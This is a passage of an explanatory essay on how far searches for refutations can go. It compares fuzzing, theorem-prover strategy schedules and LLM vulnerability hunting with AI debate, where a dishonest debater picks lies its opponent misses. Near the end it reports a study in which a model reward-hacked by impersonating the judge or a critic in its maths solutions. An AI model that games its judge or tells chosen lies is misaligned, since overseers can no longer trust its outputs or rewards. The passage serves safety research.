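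One reason may be that the feedback on guesses was inaccurate. Lean checked that some counterexample existed, but not that the proof used the one the first model had proposed. The first model could propose 7, the second could ignore it and prove the statement with 4, and the first would still be rewarded for 7. Li and colleagues report that the second model often ignored the proposed counterexample. They also warn that the second reward is easier to earn and can lead a model to favour short, easy proofs, so they gave it only a quarter of the weight of the main reward.

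### What a debater can learn from a verdict

The verdict at the end of a debate is one bit, however long the debate was, so Bob can't learn from it which of his objections helped. But a partial refutation may win more often than none, and over many debates this difference can guide training. Suppose one kind of objection raises Bob's chance of winning from 10% to 20%. By the usual statistical standards, about 200 debates with the objection and 200 without it would probably be enough to detect the difference. If the objection raises his chance only to 11%, this takes about 15,000 of each. If it has no effect unless the refutation is complete, no number of debates with the incomplete version will show a difference.

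Bob can refute, step by step, the earlier claim that patients do better at North hospital. He can first ask whether both hospitals treat similar patients, which may already make the judge doubt the comparison. He can then ask for the share of severe cases, which adds to the doubt, and compare survival among severe cases alone, which settles that part of the dispute. Training can reward Bob for asking the first question before he has learned to make the whole argument.

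Suppose Alice claims that libwebp never writes outside its memory. If the judge accepts only a file that triggers the overflow, Bob is in the same position as AFL++, and a file that fills 2,950 of the 2,954 entries counts for no more than an ordinary photograph. In a debate, however, Bob can point out that libwebp writes each table before checking it, which the judge can confirm from the code. He can then show that four valid tables can completely fill their share of the block. If the judge gives credit for these points, Bob has intermediate steps towards the refutation that no fuzzer had.

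But a judge who rewards such points can also reward false alarms. Many programs omit a check because something else makes it unnecessary. Suppose only one missing check in 20 leads to a real overflow, and the judge sides with Bob whenever he finds a missing check. Then 19 in 20 of Bob's wins come from objections to safe code, and he gains nothing by building a file that proves the overflow. A stricter judge avoids this, but also stops rewarding partial progress toward a real refutation.

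Feedback can also discourage a step that the refutation requires. To make the best argument about the hospitals, Bob may have to concede that North has the higher overall survival rate. Suppose he wins 30% of debates if he disputes that figure, 20% if he concedes it and stops there, and 90% if he concedes it and then compares patients of equal severity. If he makes the comparison after only 5% of his concessions, he wins 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 20% = 23.5% of the debates in which he concedes. Because this is below 30%, training will teach him to stop conceding, and he will have fewer chances to discover the better argument. Conceding wins more often than disputing only if he follows it with the comparison more than one time in seven.

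Developers could adapt the second reward from *Learning to Disprove* to help with this. They could take a sound argument, remove an assumption it needs, change the facts so that the assumption no longer holds, and give Bob some credit for questioning it. The credit would have to be small, or Bob might learn to ask in every debate whether the patients are similar and never look at the records. Developers could give this credit only in debates they construct, because in any other debate they do not know which assumption is false.

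## What more computing and more varied searchers add

A tester whose fuzzer gets no useful feedback can still run it on more machines or try a different kind of searcher. Extra machines bring smaller and smaller gains, and a second searcher helps only to the extent that it finds bugs the first one misses.

### Why each new bug costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed fuzzing runs on 294 open-source programs that took more than four years of processor time. They concluded that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding more bugs in the same time takes many more machines. Each additional bug might require doubling the number of machines.

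A simple model explains both results. Suppose that one random input in 10 triggers a program's first bug, one in 100 triggers its second, one in 1,000 its third, and so on. After n inputs, the expected number of bugs found is

(1 − (1 − 1/10)ⁿ) + (1 − (1 − 1/100)ⁿ) + (1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ) + …

| Inputs | Expected number of bugs found |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 2.74 |
| 10,000 | 3.74 |
| 100,000 | 4.74 |

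Every tenfold increase in inputs adds one bug. Finding one more bug in a day than one machine does therefore takes ten machines, and finding two more takes 100. But ten machines can do one machine's day of work in 2.4 hours.

The result depends on the bugs having very different probabilities. If a program instead had ten bugs that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being triggered by any input, the first 1,000 inputs would find about six of them and 10,000 would almost certainly find all ten. Böhme and Falk infer from the shape of their curves that real bugs are closer to the first case.

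The researchers simulated extra machines by taking recordings of ordinary runs and dividing the times by the number of machines, so the first result follows from the method. The simulation also assumes that every machine immediately receives all the useful inputs that the others find. In a small test with real machines, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share their inputs gained little more than 32 fuzzers with no feedback.

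### When 33 times the computing finds nothing new

Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*, tested how more computing affects the search for 54 known vulnerabilities in 22 Java projects. Nineteen came from public vulnerability records and 20 from a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. The researchers planted the other 15. In each case, the program passes an attacker's input to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file. The fuzzer Jazzer monitors these operations and reports when an input misuses one.

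The researchers first ran Jazzer on three processor cores for 12 hours per harness, then on 50 cores for 24 hours, which is 33 times the computing. In the model above, that would add about one and a half bugs, but Jazzer found the same eight vulnerabilities both times. According to Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, the developers' own account of the work, half the targets had reached 95% of their final coverage within 15 minutes.

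Fleischer and colleagues then added language-model agents to Jazzer in a system called Gondar. One agent reads the code that leads to a sensitive operation and writes inputs meant to reach it. If an input doesn't get there, a debugger shows how far it got. A second agent takes inputs that reach the operation and tries to turn them into attacks. Jazzer receives all their attempts, including the failures, and mutates them.

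| Search | Never reached | Reached but not triggered | Triggered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, standard run | 28 | 18 | 8 | $98 |
| Jazzer, large run | 25 | 21 | 8 | $3,264 |
| Gondar with GPT-5 | 12 | 5 | 37 | $2,429 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 5 | 41 | $3,051 |

A backdoor in Jenkins, a tool for building software, shows why extra attempts didn't help. It opens only if a web request contains the phrase "breakin the law". The program computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of whatever the visitor sent and compares it with the hash of the correct phrase. Changing one letter changes the whole hash, so an almost correct phrase gives a fuzzer no more feedback than a random one. Copying the expected hash into the input also fails, because the program would hash it again. But an agent that reads the code can see the phrase.

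The agents also needed the fuzzer. In the runs with GPT-5, agents and Jazzer found seven vulnerabilities only by working together. One was in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The attack requires a specially built archive file. The agent understood the attack and produced archives that were nearly right, and Jazzer then mutated them into one that worked. A simpler agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and no fuzzer triggered only 16 of the 54, even though the researchers told it where each vulnerability was.

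Every version of Gondar missed the same 11 vulnerabilities, mostly because the inputs needed to trigger them involved unusual changes to a file format or combined several formats. Gondar's developers also assembled the test set and chose a type of vulnerability that often needs carefully structured input. A larger fuzzing run might do better on simpler bugs.

### Bugs that several fuzzers miss together

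Using several fuzzers is another way to vary the search. In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran three fuzzers for 24 hours on the latest version of Magma, the suite of known bugs mentioned earlier. It now contains 127 bugs, and for each one Magma records whether the fuzzer reached the faulty code and whether it met the conditions for the failure.

AFL++ triggered 40 bugs, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. Together they triggered 43, only three more than AFL++ alone. None of them triggered the other 84 bugs. They never reached the faulty code for 50 of those, and they ran it for the other 34 without causing the failure.

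Honggfuzz found 22% of all the bugs. If its successes had been unrelated to those of AFL++, it would have found about 22% of the 87 bugs that AFL++ missed, or 19. It found at most three. All three fuzzers mutate stored inputs and keep those that reach new code, so the same bugs tend to be hard for all of them.

### Many short proof attempts

Developers of theorem provers get variety from a single program by changing its settings. Vampire has more than 200 options, and a particular choice of them is called a strategy. According to *The Vampire Diary* (2025), the prover behaves so chaotically that even experts often guess wrong about which strategy will suit a problem. Vampire therefore works through a schedule of strategies, each with a time limit. *When Agda met Vampire* (2026) explains that a strategy usually finds a proof quickly or not at all, so switching to a new one is better than persisting.

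*A Higher-Order Vampire (Short Paper)* (Bhayat and Suda, 2024) compared a schedule of strategies against one of the best single strategies on 3,914 problems in higher-order logic, which allows statements about functions and properties as well as objects.

| Problems solved within | 1 second | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good strategy | 1,811 | 1,949 | 2,094 |
| Schedule of strategies | 2,067 | 2,436 | 2,642 |

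The schedule solved almost as many problems in one second as the single strategy did in a minute. Bhayat and Suda built the schedule using the same problems, so its advantage on new problems is probably smaller.

A strategy that solves relatively few problems alone can still be useful in a schedule. In *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, an automatic search picked five strategies that complement each other. The best solved 9,265 problems alone, and all five together solved 10,719 in five times the time. The fourth was the weakest, with 5,936 problems, but it solved 243 that the first three had missed. The fifth solved 8,078 alone and added only 87. The researchers think the fourth strategy adds so much because it is the only one that first selects the premises that look relevant to the conjecture.

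They also trained a neural network to choose clauses for each strategy. Each strategy then solved 24% more problems on average, but the five together solved only 13.9% more. One likely reason is that the strategies had previously differed in how they chose clauses, and having a network choose for all of them made them more alike.

Adding strategies to an already very large set brings diminishing returns. A 20-day search without neural networks produced 569 strategies that together solved 12,720 problems. Adding the results of a second 20-day search, which used neural networks, raised the total to 13,247.

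Competition results show that a weaker but different prover can solve problems the strongest one misses. Vampire won every division of the main annual competition in July 2026, for the second year in a row, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026). In the 2025 higher-order division, TPTP's results show that Vampire 5.0 solved 449 of 500 problems, but other provers also solved every one of those. E solved 395, including seven that no other prover solved, and cvc5 solved 296, including three that no other prover solved. Vampire 5.0 had no such problems partly because its previous version also competed and solved many of the same ones. Still, E, cvc5 and a third prover, Zipperpin, each solved problems that both versions of Vampire missed, 15 in total.

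### Ten language models and 95 vulnerabilities

For language models, the closest comparison between repetition and variety is *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten small, inexpensive models on 95 real vulnerabilities from eight open-source projects. Each model searched for every vulnerability four times, both with and without a short security briefing that it first wrote about the code. A larger model judged whether any of the reports described the right flaw, including its cause and how an attacker could use it.

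The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 in four passes. Across the ten models, four passes found about 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities than one pass did. A single pass by GPT-5.6 luna therefore found roughly 45 to 53. If all the vulnerabilities had been equally hard and the passes independent, even the lower figure would imply about 88 after four passes:

95 × (1 − (50/95)⁴) ≈ 88.

The actual total was much lower because the model kept finding many of the same vulnerabilities and missing many of the same others.

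Mixing models helped slightly more than rerunning the best one. One pass from each of the four leading models found 68 vulnerabilities on average, compared with 65 for four passes of the best model, GPT-5.6 luna. Twelve passes split across three inexpensive models found 70 and cost $66, about half the $128 for the four GPT-5.6 luna passes. The researchers chose these combinations after seeing the results, so the advantage may be smaller on other code.

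With the briefing, the ten models together found 84 of the 95 vulnerabilities in 40 passes and missed 11. The best model missed 30 and the weakest missed 57. If their misses were unrelated, the chance that all ten would miss a given vulnerability would be the product of their miss rates, about one in 3,000, and we would expect about 0.03 shared misses in total. The 11 actual shared misses show that some vulnerabilities are hard for all of these models. Nine of the 11 are in C programs, including subtle errors in how curl checks security certificates. Simecek and colleagues suggest that in C the evidence for a flaw is often spread over many functions, some of them outside the files the models received.

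Changing the prompt made a smaller difference. Without the briefing, the models together missed 16 vulnerabilities instead of 11, but the average model found only about two fewer. The briefing also increased the number of distinct reports per vulnerability found from 3.4 to 4.1, which means more work for whoever checks them.

The figure of 11 probably understates the shared blind spots of language models. Simecek and colleagues worked for AISLE, a company that sells AI-based vulnerability detection. AISLE's AI had found all 95 vulnerabilities, so the test could not include bugs that system had missed. The models also had an easier task than a real search, because they were told which files to examine. However, the study did not test the largest models, which might find some of the 11.

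### Debaters that are copies of one model

Bob could use more computing in a debate by having many copies of himself look for objections before he speaks. Suppose that for half of all false claims, each copy has a 50% chance of finding a refutation, and for another 30% of them, each copy has a 10% chance. The remaining 20% are in a blind spot, where no copy ever finds the refutation. The table compares the results with what we would expect if every claim were equally hard.

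| Copies of Bob | False claims refuted | Expected if all claims were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 10 | 69% | 96% |
| 100 | 80% | Almost 100% |

The first ten copies help a lot, but no number of copies can refute more than 80% of false claims. Someone who measured only the single-copy rate and assumed that all false claims were equally hard to refute would be far too confident in a claim that survived 100 copies. If half of all claims were false to begin with, that claim would still have a 17% chance of being false.

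A different model could help with the blind spot. If it also missed 20% of false claims, but its misses were unrelated to Bob's, both would miss only 4%, compared with 20% if they had the same blind spot. The models in HoF-Bench were between these two cases, since the best one missed 30 vulnerabilities in four passes and all ten together missed 11. Capture-recapture methods from ecology can also help estimate how much all the searchers missed, based on the overlap in what they found.

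Copies of one model have more in common than two different models do, because they have the same training and weights. In the usual form of debate training, Alice and Bob are copies of the same model. If Alice makes a mistake because the model misunderstands something, Bob probably misunderstands it too. If so, neither notices the error, and the judge sees a claim that nobody disputes.

Developers can give different tasks to copies of a single model. As in a strategy schedule, one copy could check Alice's figures, another could look for missing assumptions and a third could try to prove the opposite claim, each starting afresh. The Gondar results suggest that tools may add more than instructions do. A copy of Bob that can run a fuzzer, query a database or call a theorem prover can find refutations that the model would not think of on its own.

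Training may gradually reduce this variety. If all the copies learn from the same judge, they may come to prefer the objections that judge rewards most often, much as Vampire's strategies became more alike once neural networks chose their clauses. Developers could check for this by tracking whether the number of false claims that only one copy refutes falls during training.

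## Estimating the risk left after a search finds nothing

Each further bug tends to take exponentially more computing to find than the last, so every search has to stop at some point. If it has found nothing, statisticians can use the record of failed attempts to estimate how likely the next attempt would have been to succeed.

### The rule of three

Suppose every attempt has the same unknown probability p of finding a refutation, and the attempts are independent. All n attempts then fail with probability

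(1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance of n failures in a row falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. If p were larger, the chance would be below 5%. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on p and call this the rule of three. After 300 failures, for example, p is probably below 1%.

The bound applies only to the next attempt. If p is exactly 3/n, another n attempts have a 95% chance of finding a counterexample. A fuzzer that found nothing today could therefore still be very likely to find something tomorrow. It would have to run for about 58 days without finding anything before the rule put the next day's chance below 5%.

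A low p also doesn't mean that the claim is probably true. If a false claim has a refutation that turns up once in 10,000 attempts, a search of 200 attempts will miss it 98% of the time. Residual risk is a probability about the search. To convert it into the probability that the claim is false, a judge needs the miss rate used in the earlier formula for a fruitless search.

### Counting what appeared only once

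The rule of three uses only the number of attempts. The Good-Turing estimate also uses what happened in them. The Fuzzing Book traces it to the Second World War, when Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good were working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. It estimates the probability that the next attempt will show something new as

f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of things that appeared exactly once in n attempts.

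To see why this works, pick one attempt at random from the record and imagine that it had come last. It would have been a new discovery only if no other attempt showed the same thing, and the share of attempts for which that is true is f₁/n. More formally, if behaviour i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of behaviours that appear exactly once is the sum of n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all behaviours. Dividing by n gives

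Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is exactly the probability that the last attempt shows something that the first n − 1 did not.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this to a week-long run of AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads JPEG images. AFL recorded the path each input took through the code, and AddressSanitizer turned memory errors into crashes.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
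| Paths found | 4,944 | 5,127 |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Good-Turing estimate | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Time since the last new path | 17 min 44 s | 31 s |

After a day, 95 divided by 124.8 million gives about 8 in 10 million, or one new path for every 1.3 million inputs. At AFL's speed, that is one every 15 minutes. New paths had become about ten times rarer, but a tester who looked only at the time since the last new path would have concluded that the search was speeding up. Böhme found that this indicator can change by up to four orders of magnitude within a minute.

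AFL had found no crashes, and Böhme treats 8 in 10 million as an upper bound on the probability that the next input causes one. The rule of three gives 3 divided by 124.8 million, which is about 30 times lower. If AFL's inputs were independent draws from an unchanging distribution, the rule of three would give the tighter bound on crashes. But the Good-Turing estimate also shows whether the search is still making discoveries, which matters for a fuzzer like AFL because it builds on each discovery to make more.

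Estimating how many paths remain is harder. A formula called Chao1 uses the number of paths seen once and the number seen twice, f₂, and puts the number of unseen paths at about

f₁² / (2f₂).

After 12 hours, AFL had seen 70 paths exactly twice, so the formula gives about 1,430 unseen paths, roughly three times the 448 more that AFL found by the end of the week. After 24 hours, with 42 paths seen twice, the formula gives 107, less than half of the 265 that AFL went on to find.

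### Program behaviours as species

Böhme's framework borrows these formulas from ecology. An ecologist counting the insect species in a rainforest can catch only a small sample, and most species are rare. Each test input corresponds to a captured insect, and each program behaviour, such as a path or a crash, corresponds to a species. Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare behaviours a fuzzer has already found contain almost all the available information about those it has not found. He tested the formulas on six programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and the formulas' errors shrank as the runs got longer.

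The framework relates three quantities:

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ expected number of new elements per trial.

Suppose that one input in 100 reaches a part of the program that no earlier input reached. Each of these inputs runs 50 new lines of code, and one in 1,000 of these inputs crashes the program. The discovery probability is then 1 in 100, the expected number of new lines per input is 0.5, and the residual risk is 1 in 100,000.

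Residual risk can't exceed the discovery probability because every new crash is a new behaviour, though most new behaviours are harmless. The discovery probability can't exceed the expected number of new elements because every input that reveals something new reveals at least one new element, and often many.

The first of these inequalities holds only if the tester counts crashes as behaviours in their own right, as Böhme does. It can fail if the tester counts only lines of code. Automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times, so an input that triggered the flaw might not have run any new lines.

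The gap between residual risk and discovery probability can also be very large. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* measured it on four programs with bugs that a simple fuzzer finds within a day. The paper's own estimates, which are more accurate than Good-Turing's, were on average about 40 to 350 times the true residual risk. Good-Turing's were about 125 to 3,600 times the true risk. Overestimating the risk is safe, but it may lead a tester to continue long after the search has stopped being worthwhile.

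### Searchers that learn as they go

All these formulas assume that every attempt comes from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer violates this assumption because it stores inputs that reach new code and mutates them further. In the "bad!" program, a fuzzer that changes one character at a time can't get from "good" to "bad!" in one step. Once it has stored "bad?", each mutation of that input has a 1 in 1,024 chance of causing the crash. The inputs it tried before finding "bad?" give no evidence of this increase in risk.

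The risk is therefore higher than the past record suggests. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this effect adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for fuzzers without feedback systematically and substantially underestimate the true risk for fuzzers that use feedback. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer before the true risk reaches that level.

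Ten minutes into the run on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and Böhme's extrapolation predicted that coverage would reach 71.7% after five more minutes. It reached 83.3%. *When Should We Stop Testing?*, a poster by Lee and Böhme, compares predicted and actual rates of new discoveries on five C libraries. The actual rate was on average between 1.6 and 800 times the rate predicted by a formula that ignores learning, and between 1.17 and 7 times the rate predicted by one that allows for it.

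Adaptive bias fades as discoveries become rarer, because the fuzzer then keeps mutating the same stored inputs and behaves increasingly like a fuzzer without feedback. But it is hard to tell from the record of discoveries when the fuzzer has stopped adapting. Just before the six-hour mark, the number of paths in libjpeg-turbo seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000. Then AFL suddenly found many more, and the final estimate of the total was 5,408.

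### Discoveries that arrive together

Good-Turing can also overestimate the remaining risk. An input that reaches a new part of a program usually runs many new lines at once. Each of those lines has then appeared in exactly one input, so a single discovery raises f₁ by the number of new lines.

*Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* illustrates this with an imaginary program that has a rarely visited branch about 1,000 elements long. After 99 runs, four elements have appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 4/99, or about 0.04. After the 100th run enters the rare branch, 1,021 elements have appeared exactly once. The estimate jumps to 1,021/100, or 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

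The paper's remedy is to count runs instead of elements. The estimate is the number of runs that contain at least one element seen in no other run, divided by the total number of runs. In the example, three of the 100 runs contain such an element, so the estimate is 0.03.

The researchers tested both estimators on eight real programs, with AFL++'s feedback turned off to avoid adaptive bias. In one 24-hour run on the font library FreeType, 425 elements appeared exactly once, but they came from only 59 inputs. The researchers then generated as many new inputs as in the whole first run, and 58 of these showed something new. Counting inputs had predicted 59, close to the actual 58, while counting elements had predicted 425, about seven times too many. Across the eight programs, the new estimator's median error was one fifth of Good-Turing's.

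The new estimator can save a lot of computing. On SQLite, the true discovery probability fell below 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. The new estimator reached that threshold after 7.2 minutes, while Good-Turing took almost six hours. On the image library libpng, where few discoveries arrived together, the two estimators were about equally accurate.

Adaptive bias and grouped discoveries are separate sources of error that can affect the same estimate. Suppose the next input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing something new, and each discovery brings 20 new elements. Counting elements gives an estimate of 20 in 1,000, which is too high. Now suppose the fuzzer has only just started reaching this code, so discoveries were 100 times rarer in the recorded inputs than they are now. The estimate becomes 1 in 5,000, which is too low. If discoveries had been 20 times rarer instead, the two errors would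 have cancelled out, but a tester can't tell when this happens.

Corrections for learning fuzzers remain inaccurate. The 2021 paper proposed one estimator that uses only the data since the fuzzer last stored an input, and another that combines separate estimates for each stored input. In the dependency-aware paper's tests on the eight programs with feedback turned on, the estimator based on recent data was too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average, and the combined one was too high by a factor of about 70. Counting inputs instead of elements reduced the overestimate to a factor of about 33. The overestimate is much safer because it leads a tester to waste computing rather than stop too early.

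### Estimating unseen flaws from overlap

Capture-recapture uses the number of flaws that two searchers both found to estimate how many neither found. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many in the next catch already have a mark.

Suppose two people independently review the same argument. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 20 flaws, or 60%. If that reviewer also found 60% of all the flaws, the total is

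15 / 0.6 = 25.

Between them, the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different flaws, so the estimate is that two remain unseen.

This assumes that a flaw one reviewer found is no easier for the other to find than any other flaw. In practice, some flaws are easy for everyone and some are hard for everyone. Suppose an argument has 20 easy flaws, each of which either reviewer finds with probability 80%, and 20 hard ones, each of which either finds with probability 10%. On average, each reviewer finds 18 flaws, and 13 of them are on both lists. The formula gives

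18 × 18 / 13 ≈ 25.

The two reviewers again find 23 different flaws between them, and the estimate is again that two remain. But there are 40 flaws in total, so they have missed 17. The published lists of findings would look almost the same in both cases.

The Magma results described earlier allow a check of the formula against a known total. AFL++ triggered 40 bugs and Honggfuzz 28, with at least 25 in common. The formula therefore gives an estimate of at most 40 × 28 / 25, or about 45 bugs, but Magma contains 127.

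The estimate is too high if the reviewers look for different things. If one checks only the figures and the other only the logic, they may find no flaws in common, and the formula then divides by zero. Choosing reviewers who search differently finds more flaws but makes this method less reliable for estimating how many remain.

### Firefox after years of fuzzing

Even a perfect estimate describes only the searcher that produced the data. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from its seeds and mutations. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out that determining exactly which code a fuzzer can reach would amount to solving software verification. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimate covers an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's.

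A better searcher can find many more bugs in software that has already been searched for years. Mozilla had long used fuzzers on its Firefox browser when, in April 2026, it released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities it had found with Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them as high severity, which means that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Of those 423, roughly 300 were found with Mythos Preview and fewer than 40 with fuzzing and other older internal methods.

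One of the bugs resembles the flaw in FFmpeg. A web page can make a table cell span all the remaining rows, and if the table has more than 65,535 rows, a 16-bit number inside Firefox overflows. The file that triggers this is extremely small, but fuzzers missed the bug for years. Another bug, in code that transforms XML documents, was 20 years old.

Mozilla built the new system on top of its existing fuzzing infrastructure. The model received a file, looked for a bug in it, and wrote a test case to prove the bug was real. Mozilla rates bugs as high severity based on symptoms such as the memory errors that AddressSanitizer reports, so for many of these bugs, fuzzers already had a suitable oracle and lacked only the right input. Bugs that let an attacker escape the restricted process that displays web pages also needed a different setup, in which the model could modify Firefox's code to act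 as an attacker who had already taken over that process. Mozilla describes such bugs as notoriously difficult to find by fuzzing.

Suppose Mozilla's fuzzers had tried a trillion inputs in a row without a new crash. The rule of three would put the chance of a new crash on the next input below 3 in a trillion. That bound could be correct even if all 271 vulnerabilities were still in the browser, because it applies only to the next input from the same fuzzers.

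Other models found bugs that fuzzing had missed both before and after Mythos Preview did. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, report that Claude Opus 4.6 had already found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them high severity. In May, Mozilla acknowledged that it had not yet found all the hidden bugs. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more previously unknown vulnerabilities, which Mozilla rated high severity, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

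Mozilla said in April that it had seen no category or complexity of vulnerability that people could find and Mythos Preview could not (quoted in LWN's *Firefox*, 2026). The 81 later bugs don't contradict this, because a searcher that can find every kind of bug can still miss many individual ones. Some of the 81 may also be in code added after April.

These totals don't show which model is better, because the models searched different versions of Firefox with different tools. They also can't be used for a capture-recapture estimate, because Mozilla fixed each model's bugs before the next model searched, so the lists couldn't overlap. To estimate how many bugs remain, Mozilla would have to give several models the same version and compare their findings before fixing anything.

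### Forecasting outputs too rare to sample

Developers can sometimes measure how likely a language model is to produce an output it has never produced before. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and multiplying the probabilities of the successive pieces of a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that a small test would miss. For each query in a test set, they estimated the probability that the model would respond with a particular unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probability in the set rose predictably as they added queries, so they could extrapolate to up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

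As a simplified example, suppose the highest probability that any single query produces the behaviour is 1 in 10 million among 100 queries, 1 in a million among 1,000, and 1 in 100,000 among 10,000. The model has probably never shown the behaviour in these tests. But if the pattern continues, the worst of 10 million queries will produce it 1% of the time. The rule of three would not use these probabilities, only the fact that the behaviour did not appear.

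Developers could measure a debater in the same way. For a false claim whose refutation they know, they could calculate how likely Bob is to write that refutation, even if he has never done so. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, running more copies of Bob will probably help. If it is 1 in 10¹⁵, he needs different training or better tools. The calculation is difficult because Bob could phrase the same objection in thousands of ways, and the developers would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. It also doesn't work for a claim whose refutation nobody knows. A forecast across many claims is reliable only if future claims resemble those in the test.

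### A debater's list of objections

Suppose 200 copies of Bob each write one objection to Alice's claim that patients do better at North hospital, and the judge rejects all of them. A developer sorts the objections by meaning and finds 40 different kinds, ten of which appear only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, the next copy has a 10/200 = 5% chance of raising a new kind of objection. By the rule of three, its chance of refuting the claim is below 1.5%. But if that chance were as high as 1.5%, another 100 copies would have a 78% chance of producing at least one refutation.

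Even these modest conclusions depend on how Bob produced the list. If one copy writes 20 objections in a row, it will avoid repeating itself. All 20 then appear exactly once, and the Good-Turing estimate is 100%, however few ideas Bob has left. The developer therefore needs to collect the objections from separate copies that can't see each other's answers. During a real debate, Bob sees what he and Alice have already said, so his objections are not independent.

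The estimate also depends on how the developer groups the objections. AFL has a fixed rule for deciding whether two inputs took the same path, but there is no such rule for deciding whether two objections mean the same thing. If broader categories put all ten rare objections into larger groups, the Good-Turing estimate would drop from 5% to zero, even though Bob had not changed.

Broad categories can also break the rule that residual risk never exceeds the discovery probability. Suppose a copy of Bob asked about severity but explained the point badly, and the judge rejected it. A later copy might win by explaining the same point clearly. That refutation would not involve a new kind of objection, so the chance of a refutation could be higher than the chance of finding a new kind.

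Training adds adaptive bias, because each verdict changes what Bob tends to say. A fuzzer normally keeps the inputs that led to new code, so its record tends to understate what it can find next. But Bob can also lose abilities. If he has stopped making a type of objection because it rarely won, estimates based on his earlier debates will overstate what he can find next. Developers can avoid this problem by freezing the model before they collect objections, but the estimate then applies only to that version.

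Capture-recapture is especially risky with copies of one model. Two copies of Bob will tend to find the same flaws, so the formula will give a low estimate of how many remain, whether or not both copies are missing the same ones. Comparing Bob's findings with those of a different model or a human reviewer would be more informative.

The rule of three is more useful when each trial is a whole debate about a separate false claim. Suppose developers draw 300 false claims at random from a large collection, and a frozen version of Bob refutes every one. His miss rate on that collection is probably below 1%. If half of all claims are false, and the judge never accepts a bogus refutation, a claim that survives Bob's search has at most about a 1% chance of being false. This estimate holds only for claims drawn the same way as the test claims, so it doesn't apply when an opponent chooses which false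 claim to defend.

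## Accidental bugs and deliberately chosen lies

Programmers introduce most bugs by accident, without knowing how anyone will test the code. Training, by contrast, rewards a dishonest debater for telling lies that its opponent fails to refute. A detection rate measured on randomly drawn lies can therefore be much higher than the rate for lies a debater chooses.

### How choice changes a detection rate

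Suppose that Bob can refute 99% of lies, and that Alice could defend a false answer with any of 500 different ones. If his success on each lie is independent of the others, the chance that he could refute all 500 is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

There is then about a 99% chance that Bob would fail to refute at least one lie. If Alice always knows which one, Bob loses about 99% of these debates, although he would win 99% of them if she chose at random. To cut her chance of winning to 5%, he would have to be able to refute about 9,999 of every 10,000 lies.

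Alice will usually have only a rough idea of what Bob will miss. Suppose she correctly flags 80% of the lies he would miss, but also flags 5% of those he would catch. Out of 10,000 lies, Bob would miss 100. Alice flags 80 of these and 495 others. If she tells only the lies she has flagged, Bob's miss rate rises from 1% to 14% (80 out of 575).

Bob's misses may also not be independent. If he misses every lie on 1% of questions and none on the rest, having 500 lies to choose from doesn't help Alice on any given question. Real debaters are probably between these two cases, with many questions having some lies that are hard to refute.

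Bob also trains against the lies Alice tells. If she keeps using one lie that works, he gets a lot of practice against it, and once he learns the refutation she has to find another. But he can learn to refute a lie only if he finds the refutation in at least some debates. The lies that still work at the end of training are therefore likely to be the ones he could not learn to refute.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a language model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the model trained without an opponent, it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

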